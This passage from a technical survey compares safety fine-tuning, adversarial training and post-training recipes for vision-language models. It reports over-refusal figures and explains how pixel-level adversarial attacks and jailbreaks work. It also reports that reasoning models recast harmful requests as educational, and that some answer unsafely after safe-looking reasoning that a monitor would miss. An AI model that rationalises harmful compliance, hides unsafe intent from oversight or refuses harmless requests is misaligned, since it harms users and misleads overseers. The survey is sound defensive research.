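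The scores depend heavily on the judge. The judge in *ContraSafe-VL* rated the original Qwen2-VL-7B safe on 80% of VLSBench. Hu and colleagues had reported 13.8% for the same model and test, using a judge that counted only refusals and proper warnings as safe. The *ContraSafe-VL* judge also helped label the training data, so its scores may favor models trained on that data. None of the eight benchmarks includes the rewordings from *Safety Mirage*, so it remains open whether the image pairs solve that problem in practice.

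### Requests to point at something

Refusals can also fail to carry over to a new kind of output. Shayegani and colleagues found that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when they have to mark a place on the image instead of writing an answer. The gap was even wider for questions that invite a stereotype about people in a photo, where the average refusal rate fell from 75.9% to 16.7%. In that test, 64.5% of one model's reasoning texts supported refusal, but the model still marked a target in over 99% of cases.

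System prompts that told the models to refuse dangerous requests did not close the gap. One of these prompts also offered a way to refuse by giving meaningless coordinates. With that prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 43.7% of harmless written questions in one test, up from none.

Shayegani and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on harmful requests with refusals. They added 1,548 ordinary pointing tasks and harmless requests with correct answers from the original model. Variants of this mixture show which examples matter:

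| Form of the safety examples | Harmful pointing requests refused | Harmful questions refused | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 9.7% | 78.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions only | 1.8% | 86.5% | 27.3% |
| Pointing requests only | 94.2% | 95.6% | 55.0% |
| Both | 96.5% | 92.9% | 24.7% |

Training the model to refuse harmful pointing requests also taught it to refuse harmful questions, but training on questions alone made it more willing to point at harmful targets. This is good evidence that safety data has to include every kind of output. Training on the full mixture also helped in robot-safety scenarios absent from the training data, where refusal of harmful pointing requests rose from 4.9% to 68.9%. The model's accuracy on ordinary pointing tasks stayed at about 65%.

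### Over-refusal and other costs

Over-refusal is the most serious side effect, and its measured size varies enormously between tests. These figures all come from models trained on VLGuard:

| Model and training | Harmless requests from | Refused before → after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLGuard only | XSTest (text only) | 8.8% → 58.4% | Zong and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples | XSTest (text only) | 8.8% → 19.2% | Zong and colleagues |
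| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLGuard mixed in | VLGuard | 0.4% → 4.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLGuard mixed in | SPA-VL | 14.7% → 68.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, VLGuard | MOSSBench | 21% → 95% | Cited by Shayegani and colleagues |

Over-refusal looks minor on VLGuard's own test, but the same model refuses two out of three harmless questions from SPA-VL. A team that tests only with questions like those in its training data will therefore badly underestimate over-refusal. Tests of general ability don't reveal it either. After training on VLGuard alone, LLaVA's average score on image-and-text tests barely changed (from 61.4 to 61.6), even though it refused most of the harmless XSTest questions.

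Adding ordinary examples is an easy way to reduce over-refusal. Zong and colleagues added 5,000 and got almost the same result whether they used LLaVA's own training data or text-only instructions. More safety data does not necessarily make over-refusal worse. With ContraSafe-VL, Qwen2-VL's average over-refusal on two tests rose from 4.1% with 1,000 examples to 8.9% with 20,000, then fell to 6.3% with the full dataset.

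Fine-tuning on a small dataset takes little computation. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard and the ordinary examples took less than an hour on two A100 processors, about 1% of what the model's original training required. Producing the data can require far more resources. Zong and colleagues stopped at 2,000 images because GPT-4V was expensive. ContraSafe-VL needed nine candidate answers to each request, or about 478,000 in total, as well as image editing and several large models as judges.

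Safety fine-tuning usually reduces other abilities only slightly, but the loss depends on the model and method. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on a visual mathematics test fell from 55.2 to 49.8 after SFT on ContraSafe-VL, then recovered to 54.3 after the preference training. Unlearning on images did more damage to IDEFICS, whose accuracy on ordinary image questions fell from 24% to about 12%, while LLaVA-1.5's hardly changed. Later fine-tuning for another purpose may also weaken refusals again, much as instruction tuning on images did originally.

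## Adversarial training against manipulated images

Safety fine-tuning on VLGuard did not stop attacks that optimize the image itself. Adversarial training prepares a model for such attacks by running them during training, whether they are designed to elicit harmful answers or false descriptions.

### An attack inside every training step

Let $m$ be the image, $q$ the question, $y$ the correct answer and $\delta$ the change to the image. With $\mathcal{L}$ as the usual SFT loss, the objective is

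$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, m+\delta,\, q,\, y)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples. The inner part looks for the change that makes the correct answer least likely. The outer part then adjusts the model to make that answer likely again for the changed image.

The limit $\varepsilon$ applies separately to each color value in the image. These values run from 0 to 255, so with a limit of 8/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. People rarely notice changes this small. But a photo of 336 by 336 pixels has about 339,000 values, and an attacker can choose whether to raise or lower each one.

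The usual way to search for a harmful change is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}$ shows whether raising or lowering each color value would increase the loss. PGD moves every value by $\alpha$ in that direction and cuts back any total change beyond the limit. If the limit is 4/255 and $\alpha$ is 2/255, a value of 120 might move to 122 in the first step and 124 in the second. A third step in the same direction would leave it at 124.

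Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, about as much work as an ordinary training step. Running three PGD steps before each model update therefore takes roughly four times as much computation, which would lengthen LLaVA-1.5's instruction tuning from 20 hours to about 80. The method needs no new labels because it reuses the existing questions and answers.

Researchers test models with much stronger attacks than they use in training. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that the strongest attacks take too long to run at every training step, and that training with PGD, a faster attack, also gives some protection against stronger ones.

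### Retraining only the vision encoder

Early defenses for vision-language models applied adversarial training to the vision encoder alone. FARE, from 2024, trains a new encoder $g$ to match the original encoder $g_{\text{orig}}$:

$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert g_{\text{orig}}(m) - g(m+\delta)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The target is the vector that the original encoder produces for the clean photo. If the new encoder came close enough to this target, the projector and language model would receive nearly the same input as before, so a team could swap the encoder into an existing model without retraining the rest. The loss also limits how much the vectors for clean photos can change, because $\delta$ can be zero. FARE trains on photos without labels or captions. Sim-CLIP, also from 2024, likewise keeps the new vectors close to the original ones.

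An older method, TeCoA, instead trains the encoder to match each manipulated photo to its class label. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) compared encoders trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. On unmanipulated images, TeCoA classified 63.3% of ImageNet correctly but averaged 43.3% on 16 other collections. FARE scored 50.6% on ImageNet and averaged 50.3% on the others. TeCoA had apparently specialized in ImageNet's categories, which is a serious weakness in a model meant to describe any photo.

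FARE and Sim-CLIP have to resist attacks while imitating an encoder that was not trained to resist them. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that this requirement limits how robust such encoders can become.

### Starting from a robust encoder

Malik and colleagues built versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with different vision encoders and attacked each one with full access to its parameters. Their best encoder was adversarially pretrained on a very large set of web images and text, without having to imitate ordinary CLIP. For some versions, they also used adversarial training during instruction tuning, with three PGD steps and a perturbation limit of 4/255. This stage updated the projector and language model but kept the encoder fixed.

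The strongest attack in the main tests had a limit of 8/255. It used several correct captions or answers for each image, then reran with greater numerical precision on the images that the first attempt had failed to disrupt. The caption scores below are average CIDEr scores on two collections, and the question scores are average accuracy on four other collections. Each test used 500 images.

| Encoder and training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
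|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary CLIP + adversarial instruction tuning | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |
| Encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder adversarially pretrained on images and text | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Same encoder + adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

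Most of the improvement came from the encoder. Replacing FARE with the pretrained encoder raised the caption score under attack by 28.5 points, while adversarial instruction tuning added only 1.9. Even the best model in the table still lost more than half of its caption score under attack.

Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's weakness to the requirement to stay close to CLIP. They may be right, but their pretrained encoder also learned from far more data than FARE, which they trained on ImageNet, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. The evidence that training on class labels does harm is stronger. A larger version of the pretrained encoder scored 100.0 on clean captions and 44.2 under attack, while the version with further adversarial training on ImageNet scored only 82.9 and 32.9.

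This larger encoder almost matched ordinary CLIP at captioning clean images and did slightly better under attack than the smaller encoder with adversarial instruction tuning. A team that mainly needs captions might therefore do better with a larger robust encoder than with adversarial instruction tuning. But on OKVQA, whose questions can't be answered from the photo alone, the larger encoder scored 26.9% under attack, compared with 31.4% for the smaller one with adversarial instruction tuning.

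Malik and colleagues also propose a way to choose an encoder that takes little compute, before training a full model. They train a single linear layer to convert a robust encoder's vectors into CLIP's, then test how well the result classifies attacked images. The encoders with large-scale image-text pretraining did much better on this test than those trained only on ImageNet, and the full models later showed the same pattern.

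### Why an ordinary encoder is a bad starting point

Adversarial instruction tuning made the model with ordinary CLIP worse on clean images without improving its robustness, probably because the manipulation destroys most of the image's information before it reaches the language model. Even a weaker attack with a limit of 4/255 cut this model's caption score from 100.3 to 9.6. The language model is then trained to give correct answers about things its input no longer shows. As with SFT on details the model can't detect, the best it can do is guess from the question and rely less on the image.

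Malik and colleagues call a robust encoder a strict prerequisite for adversarial training of the whole model. Their experiment supports this only when the encoder is kept fixed during training. It doesn't test whether an ordinary encoder could become robust if trained with the rest of the model.

Updating an encoder that was already robust lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, perhaps because the relatively small instruction-tuning dataset undid some of what the encoder had learned in pretraining. Adding adversarial training to the earlier stage that matches images to text didn't help much, with scores of 42.0 for captions and 30.7% for questions.

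The number of PGD steps mattered less than one might expect. With one step instead of three, which would roughly halve the training compute, the model scored 42.1 and 27.3% under attack. Five steps took more compute than three and gave slightly worse scores, 42.7 and 29.8%.

### When the loss of clean performance is worth it

Whether a defense improves average performance depends on how many images are manipulated. If it lowers the clean score by $c$ points and raises the score under attack by $g$ points, the share of manipulated images at which it breaks even is

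$$s^\star = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

Replacing ordinary CLIP with the adversarially pretrained encoder lowers caption scores by 4.2 points on clean images and raises them by 40.5 points under attack. The replacement therefore improves the average score only if the share of manipulated images exceeds $s^\star$, which is about 9% for both captions and questions. Adding adversarial instruction tuning lowers clean caption scores by another 4.0 points and raises scores under attack by 1.9, so it improves the average only if at least 68% of images are manipulated. For questions, the threshold is 36%.

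Few applications will receive that many manipulated images. But this calculation weights all mistakes equally, and an error chosen by an attacker can do much more damage than a slightly worse caption. For an agent that can send emails or make payments, a defense could be worthwhile even if attacks are rare.

Malik and colleagues also tested attacks meant to produce a particular output, such as "Please Reset Your Password". The attack ran for 10,000 steps on 25 photos, with three target captions each. It succeeded almost every time against ordinary CLIP. FARE resisted some of these attacks at a limit of 4/255 but largely failed at 8/255, while the models with the pretrained encoder mostly resisted them. With only 75 attempts per model and limit, the exact success rates are uncertain, but the difference is large.

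Giving a model two encoders, one robust and one ordinary, can avoid the loss of clean performance, but it removes most of the robustness because an attacker only has to fool the ordinary encoder. In a weaker test with a limit of 8/255, adding ordinary CLIP to a model with a robust encoder raised its clean score on COCO captions from 110.4 to 125.9 but lowered its score under attack from 75.6 to 10.9. A model with ordinary CLIP alone scored 8.4 under attack.

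### Attackers who do not know the encoder

The attacks described so far all assume that the attacker has the model's parameters. An attacker without them can make the image using another model and hope that it also fools the target. Malik and colleagues found that success depends mainly on whether the two models have similar encoders. Images made to fool LLaVA with ordinary CLIP lowered that model's COCO caption score to 2.0, but a model with the same language model and a robust encoder scored 109.8 on them, almost as high as on clean photos. The ordinary model still scored 113.8 on images made to fool the robust one.

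Keeping the encoder secret might therefore give some protection, but many vision-language models use a public CLIP encoder, which an attacker could guess. Attackers can also optimize an image against several encoders at once. In one such test on 100 photos, with a limit of 16/255, the models with adversarially pretrained encoders identified the main object 10 to 12 percentage points more often than the next best robust model.

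### Jailbreaks, hallucination and fog

The robust models had no special training against jailbreaks, but they were still harder to jailbreak with manipulated images. Malik and colleagues combined such images with about 1,200 prompts designed to elicit toxic text, and a classifier counted the toxic answers:

| Encoder and training | Limit 16/255 | Limit 64/255 | Limit 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
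| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| Adversarially pretrained encoder | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| Same + adversarial instruction tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At the smallest limit, the best model gave about a third as many toxic answers as the ordinary one. It kept an advantage at 128/255, where the changes are plainly visible, while FARE did worse than ordinary CLIP. Some of the remaining toxic answers may have nothing to do with the image, since the prompts themselves invite toxic text. The classifier measures toxic language, not whether an answer gives useful help with something dangerous.

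The counts probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve. A limit of 64/255 allows every change that a limit of 16/255 does, so a perfect attack could never do worse with the higher limit. Yet ordinary CLIP's count fell from 573 to 503, which suggests that the search missed some of the most effective changes.

Robust encoders make hallucination on ordinary photos somewhat worse. The average F1 score on POPE, a yes/no test for absent objects, was 86.4 with ordinary CLIP and 77.1 with FARE. The adversarially pretrained encoder scored 83.4, or 84.8 with adversarial instruction tuning. Malik and colleagues describe this as better grounding in the image, which is true only relative to the other robust models. The 84.8 score is 1.6 points below ordinary CLIP, a gap small enough for label errors in POPE to matter, but FARE's 9.3-point gap is probably real.

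Adversarial training has a larger drawback when images show bad weather or poor lighting. The researchers applied 15 kinds of ordinary image damage, each at five levels, and measured how much the COCO caption score fell from the mildest level to the most severe. For fog, it fell by 14% with ordinary CLIP, 61% with the adversarially pretrained encoder and 84% with FARE. For low contrast, the drops were 31%, 95% and 94%. Ordinary CLIP's score fell less than the adversarially pretrained encoder's on 10 of the 15 kinds of damage, but the pretrained encoder's score fell less with JPEG compression and some kinds of noise and distortion.

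This loss may occur because adversarial training teaches the encoder to ignore faint patterns, which an attacker could have added, and fog leaves only faint patterns. A team building a model for cars or outdoor cameras should also test it on foggy and dim photos, because scores on clear photos would not show most of the loss.

### Random noise as a defense

Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to every image before the model processes it, a defense that needs no training. For LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, this raised performance under the strongest attack from near zero to a level comparable to that of the robust models. Performance on clean images hardly changed.

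This works because the attacker's changes depend on precise pixel values, while the content of an ordinary photo does not, so noise disrupts the attack much more than the photo. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for the clean and attacked versions of an image, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. With ordinary CLIP, noise raised the similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. With the adversarially trained model, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so noise could raise it only slightly.

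An attacker who expects noise can look for a change that works on average over many random noise patterns $\eta$:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta;\, m+\delta+\eta,\, q,\, y)\right]$$

Noise still helped a lot against this attack. However, Malik and colleagues say it does not protect against attackers who know everything about the defense and adapt to it. They recommend noise only when the attacker doesn't know how the images will be processed. Adding noise takes little enough compute to be a sensible extra defense, but it is a poor substitute for a robust model.

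### Why the test attack has to fit the defense

Earlier researchers had reported that small changes to the prompt, such as a warning that the image might be manipulated, made ordinary vision-language models more robust. When Malik and colleagues repeated the test with their strongest attack, the gains almost disappeared.

Similar doubts apply to the comparison in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026), which favors defenses that need no training. Over nine image collections, CLIP correctly classified an average of 18% of attacked images with FARE and 46% with COLA, a method that corrects the image's vector when someone uses the model. But the attack took only ten steps and could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range. COLA also needs a list of possible class names, which a model that answers open questions doesn't have.

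In a fair test, the attacker knows how the defense works and runs the attack until more steps stop helping. Malik and colleagues come fairly close to this for their trained models. They attack each model directly, use far more steps than in training, and double the limit. They also try other types of attack on the adversarially tuned model, with similar results.

### Combining adversarial and preference training

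Three methods from 2025 combine adversarial training with other alignment strategies or extend it to more of the model. *AdPO* (2025) applies preference optimization to the vision encoder, training the model to prefer the correct output for a clean image and reject the output that results from a manipulated one. The paper attributes the loss of performance on clean images to ordinary adversarial training having a single goal, so AdPO makes correct understanding of clean images a separate goal.

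In tests by Malik and colleagues, AdPO did better than FARE on both clean and attacked images, but under the strongest attack its robustness was about as limited as FARE's. Malik and colleagues have a competing method, but their results suggest that preference training can reduce the loss of performance on clean images without making the encoder much more robust.

*Adversary-Aware DPO* (2025) introduces ADPO, which has a different purpose from the similarly named AdPO. ADPO adds images manipulated with PGD to DPO training so that the model resists jailbreaks. The paper reports attack success rates close to zero for nearly all the jailbreaks it tested. It also reports as limitations a loss of general performance and the use of PGD as the only attack in training.

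ProEAT, the method in *E$^2$AT* (2025), trains the projector and the language model together on adversarial inputs. The paper claims near-zero attack success on three models with no real loss of performance. It measures whether models refuse harmful requests, whereas the finding that adversarial training of these two parts fails with an ordinary encoder concerns whether models describe manipulated photos correctly, so the results only seem to conflict. A model can't describe a manipulated photo correctly without the details that the attack has destroyed, but it may be able to refuse a harmful request just by reading the typed text or noticing that something is wrong with the image.

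A model could achieve a near-zero attack success rate by refusing whenever an image looks suspicious. An important additional test for ADPO and ProEAT would be how often models trained with them refuse harmless requests with slightly noisy images.

### What a pixel limit leaves out

Adversarial training protects only against the kinds of changes that its inner loop searches. A FigStep image, which contains a harmful request as printed text, is outside this range because black letters change the pixel values of a white background by up to 255, well over the training limit of 8. The attacker also wants the model to read the text correctly, so a more robust encoder might help the attack by making the text easier to read in a noisy image.

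Adversarial training also cannot prevent harm that depends on what an image means. A model that reliably recognizes a cliff edge may still give running tips without warning about the danger. Both cases need safety training on the content of requests.

The survey by Li and colleagues includes attacks that break the pixel limit in other ways. An adversarial patch changes only a small part of the image but can change that part by any amount. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the vision encoder so that the model misbehaves when the input contains a particular trigger. Some backdoors need one trigger in the image and another in the text, so a search that changes only the image would probably miss them.

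Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that making CLIP's image encoder robust did almost nothing to protect its text encoder. They used adversarial training with small spelling changes on the text encoder, which raised its accuracy in classifying news topics from 44.5% to 63.3% when an attacker could change one character. A robust text encoder matters mainly for image generators and search systems, since LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder.

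## How released models combine the strategies

Developers of released vision-language models use several of the strategies one after another. Detailed accounts of the order are available for two families of open models from 2025, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Both start with SFT and end with reinforcement learning, but the steps in between differ.

| Stage after pretraining | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
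|---|---|---|
| First | SFT on about 1.2 million examples | SFT on about 56 million examples |
| Second | Text-only distillation from a stronger model | Mixed preference optimization (MPO) on about 200,000 pairs |
| Third | Reinforcement learning on about 30,000 reasoning questions and on general tasks | Reinforcement learning on about 70,000 questions |

The last stage, reinforcement learning, can use very little data. *LoopVL* (2026) reports 16.81 billion tokens for SFT and 6 million for reinforcement learning, a ratio of about 2,800 to 1. The difference in computation is smaller, because the model also has to generate answers during reinforcement learning.

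### Qwen3-VL

*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes SFT data in which a third of the examples are text-only. The team already uses AI feedback at this stage to filter the data. Reward models from the previous generation, Qwen2.5-VL, score candidate answers for correctness, completeness, clarity and helpfulness. For the versions that reason step by step, the team also discards mathematics problems that a Qwen3 language model could solve without the picture, which is a sensible precaution against training a model to ignore images.

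The second stage, distillation, is for the smaller models. The student model first learns to imitate answers written by a stronger teacher model. It then writes its own answers, and training moves its word probabilities toward the teacher's. This phase avoids training on answers the student would never have written. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers the text-only models, says distillation takes a tenth of the GPU hours of the full four-stage training. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the same order of SFT, distillation and reward-based training for a model that also takes audio.

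Reinforcement learning has two parts. In the first, rules or code check the answers to problems in areas such as mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. The second covers a wider range of tasks, such as describing images and reading documents, and is meant to align answers with human preferences. But its rewards come from rules and from two AI judges, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Qwen3, which compare each answer with a reference, so in the terms used here it is closer to AI feedback than to RLHF.

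The Qwen team also uses this stage to correct errors that SFT has ingrained. The training includes clock reading and counting tasks in which the right answer is unexpected. One such task might show a hand with six fingers. A model that relies on habit will answer five and earn no reward.

The recipe has no DPO stage, although Yu and colleagues report in their survey that Qwen2.5-VL had one, with both image-text and text-only data.

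### InternVL3.5

*InternVL3.5* (2025) has two preference stages, MPO followed by reinforcement learning. MPO takes little computation because it trains on a fixed set of answers, which several models can share. The developers expect such methods to reach a lower performance ceiling than reinforcement learning on fresh answers, which takes much more computation. They therefore use MPO to get a good model quickly, then reinforcement learning to improve it further.

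The second of these stages uses GSPO, which, like GRPO, compares the answers in a group. Each answer gets an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer. If two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The developers therefore selected questions from the MPO data that were answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, then added questions from other datasets.

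GSPO as used here has no reference model. It limits each update through the ratio

$$s_i = \left(\frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the answers and $|y_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Once an update has moved this ratio far enough from 1 in the rewarded direction, the answer stops contributing. This keeps single steps small, but many small steps can still add up to a large change. Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, nothing in this loss ties the model to its behavior before the stage began.

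The developers report that the two stages together did better than either alone, at a fraction of the GPU time, and that models trained with MPO first needed fewer reinforcement learning steps to reach a higher score. This is evidence that the order helps with reasoning, which both stages are meant to improve, but not that it reduces hallucination or harmful answers.

InternVL3.5 also avoided the loss of text ability seen in older models. On tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, its largest version averaged 2.3 points higher than the language model it was built on. The developers credit both the text data and the reinforcement learning. These tests barely cover open-ended requests, where Zhao and colleagues found the largest losses. Other developers protect text ability through the SFT mixture. In the first of two SFT stages, *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) uses nine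 text examples for every multimodal one.

### Where safety comes in

Neither the Qwen3-VL report nor the InternVL3.5 report describes a separate safety stage in post-training. The Qwen team removes SFT examples that could produce harmful content, but this doesn't teach the model to refuse harmful requests. The Qwen3-VL report evaluates "alignment" with three tests, which cover conversation, complex instructions and hallucination, but not refusal. On HallusionBench, the hallucination test, the largest Qwen3-VL scored 66.7 with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 65.7 for GPT-5.

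Even so, both models gave mostly harmless responses in the ContraSafe-VL tests before any further training. Much of this harmlessness probably comes from the language models inside them, which had already gone through their own training.

Some other developers make safety a training goal. According to Yu and colleagues, the last stage of xGen-MM's training uses DPO to target hallucination, helpfulness and safety together. Gulati and Raval (2026) write in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* that Google trained Gemma 3 using reinforcement learning with rewards for helpfulness, safety and following instructions. Outside researchers can also add a safety stage to an open model. *DailySafe* (2026), for example, fine-tunes Qwen3-VL-8B on VLGuard and two other safety datasets, with three passes over each.

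Neither account of post-training includes adversarial training on images. The closest technique is InternVL3.5's random JPEG compression during pretraining, intended to improve performance on real-world images. It is a much weaker preparation for attacks than adversarial training, which searches for the changes that harm the model most.

Better disclosure would also require better tests. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), which presents a model for detecting unsafe content, says that few public benchmarks label whether a response is safe given the image.

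### Fine-tuning on a narrow task

The order of training stages matters because each stage changes the same parameters. A model can stop refusing harmful requests after a later stage that is unrelated to safety or that contains a small amount of harmful material.

Gulati and Raval tested the second case on Gemma3-4B. They built a dataset of about 1,800 photos of faces, each with a question that invites a racial stereotype and an answer that supplies one. They fine-tuned the model in a single pass over 1,500 examples, changing only small add-on matrices whose rank determines the number of trainable parameters.

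They then tested the model on unrelated material, 250 ordinary questions about photos and 150 text-only prompts. For each question, the model gave three answers and an AI judge rated them from 0 (aligned) to 100 (severely misaligned). The scores below are averages of the worst of the three:

| Gemma3-4B | Questions about photos | Text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.4 | – |
| After fine-tuning, rank 8 | 39.1 | 1.2 |
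| After fine-tuning, rank 128 | 70.7 | 41.2 |
| Rank 128, then fine-tuned on safe examples | 40.8 | – |
| Rank 128, with steering | 50.4 | – |

At rank 8, a developer who tested only with text would have noticed nothing. Gulati and Raval conclude that text-only tests can seriously underestimate the damage. That seems right as practical advice, but the gap doesn't prove that images are inherently the weaker point. All the harmful training examples contained a photo, so test questions with photos resembled them more. Some of the bad answers about ordinary photos were also stereotypes, which suggests that part of the score comes from the training content carrying over to other pictures of people. The text-only score of 41.2 is better evidence of a general change in behavior.

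Neither remedy fully worked. The first was another round of fine-tuning, on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated area. The second, steering, leaves the parameters alone and changes the vectors inside the model while it is writing:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha c$$

Here $h$ is the vector at a chosen layer, $c$ is the average difference between the fine-tuned and the original model at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At layer 20, the score fell to 55.3 with $\alpha = 1.1$ and to 50.4 with $\alpha = 1.7$. At layer 25, the score rose back up to 69.1 with the stronger setting, probably because the answers became less coherent. Steering is also an awkward remedy because it requires the original model, and a team that still has that model could go back to it unless it needs what the model learned in fine-tuning.

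The study tested one small model and relied on one AI judge. It also used deliberately harmful data, so it shows what a contaminated dataset can do but doesn't establish what usually happens when a company adapts a model to its own documents.

### Training for reasoning

Ordinary reasoning training is a more common case, and Lou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think in Safety*, measured its effect on safety. They tested 11 models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering. For seven of these, they also tested the model from which the developers had started. Across three jailbreak benchmarks, the attack success rate rose by an average of 11.5 percentage points. These are the results for four of the seven:

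| Reasoning model | FigStep attack success, before → after | MM-SafetyBench attack success, before → after | Safe answers on SIUO, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 55.8% → 84.8% | 38.5% → 72.3% | 37.1% → 27.0% |
| R1-Onevision | 67.2% → 72.2% | 66.5% → 79.6% | 29.9% → 17.3% |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 80.4% → 87.0% | 47.7% → 61.5% | 25.0% → 35.9% |
| MM-Eureka | 71.4% → 72.2% | 59.6% → 60.1% | 28.1% → 28.1% |

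The losses vary greatly. MM-Eureka hardly changed, and LMM-R1, which is not in the table, had the next smallest average increase in attack success. Both were trained with reinforcement learning using rule-based rewards. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning builds on answers the model already gives, while SFT on reasoning written by another model changes its behavior more. But the seven models also differ in their starting points and training data, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

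Reasoning can help when the danger is hard to see. Kimi-VL-Thinking did better than its starting model on the SIUO benchmark, which pairs images and text that are harmless separately but dangerous together. In one example, the starting model answered directly and missed the risk, while the reasoning version examined the details and found it. When a request is openly harmful, the harm is easier to recognize, but reasoning can produce an excuse for complying. Lou and colleagues found cases where the model noticed the harmful intent, then recast the request as educational or fictional and answered it.

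Monitoring LLaVA-CoT's reasoning would catch only some of its unsafe answers. On FigStep, 54.6% of its responses had both unsafe reasoning and an unsafe answer, but another 30.2% had safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer.

### Adding safety data later, or during training

Lou and colleagues then tried to repair two of the models with SFT on safety data. Their dataset, TiS, takes requests from two safety datasets, VLGuard and SPA-VL, and adds reasoning about why each request is or isn't safe. The text model DeepSeek-R1 wrote this reasoning from image descriptions and safety guidelines. An AI model and human annotators then checked the result.

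| Model and later training | FigStep attack success | MM-SafetyBench attack success | Safe answers on SIUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 72.2% | 79.6% | 17.3% |
| + VLGuard | 36.6% | 27.2% | 45.5% |
| + TiS, answers only | 20.8% | 16.4% | 63.5% |
| + TiS | 15.8% | 21.8% | 71.3% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 84.8% | 72.3% | 27.0% |
| + VLGuard | 62.6% | 14.8% | 61.7% |
| + TiS, answers only | 28.6% | 6.7% | 67.7% |
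| + TiS | 12.2% | 8.9% | 74.9% |

Most of the improvement remained when the researchers removed the reasoning from TiS, so the choice of requests and answers seems to matter more than the reasoning. The reasoning still helps, because models trained on the answers alone tended to stop reasoning and give a one-line refusal. When trained on TiS, LLaVA-CoT gave an unsafe answer after unsafe reasoning in only 0.4% of FigStep cases, but it still gave an unsafe answer after safe reasoning in 11.8%.

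On these tests, a later safety stage repaired much of the damage. Lou and colleagues added the safety data after the reasoning training, so the results don't show whether mixing it into that training would have prevented the damage.

The clearest evidence for mixing is older and comes from VLGuard, a safety dataset. Adding VLGuard to LLaVA-1.5's instruction tuning prevented most of the loss of safety on plainly worded requests, but reworded requests often got past the protection. LLaVA-1.5 is also a 2023 model whose training did not involve long reasoning.

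Mixing in harmless examples may offer limited protection. Gulati and Raval also trained Gemma3-4B on a mixture in which 10% of the examples, about 150, were harmful, and report a misalignment score of 39.1. They give the same score and margin of error for rank 8 with only harmful data, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. They describe the damage as greater when at least a quarter of the data is harmful.

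A third option is to teach safety earlier. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) does this for text-only models by placing safety data before SFT, so that later stages start from a model that has already learned to refuse. In vision-language models, the refusals would have to survive both instruction tuning on images and reasoning training, the two stages that weakened refusals in the experiments above.

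## Studies that compare strategies on the same model

Published gains don't reliably show which strategy works best, because papers differ in much more than the strategy. The results on Object HalBench and VLSBench showed that the same model's score can shift by tens of points with different preference pairs and settings, or with a different judge.

Differences in starting scores also distort the comparison. A method that removes half of a model's errors gains 25 points if the error rate starts at 50%, but only 5 points if it starts at 10%. So a large gain on LLaVA-1.5 is not evidence that a method is better than one with a small gain on a newer model.

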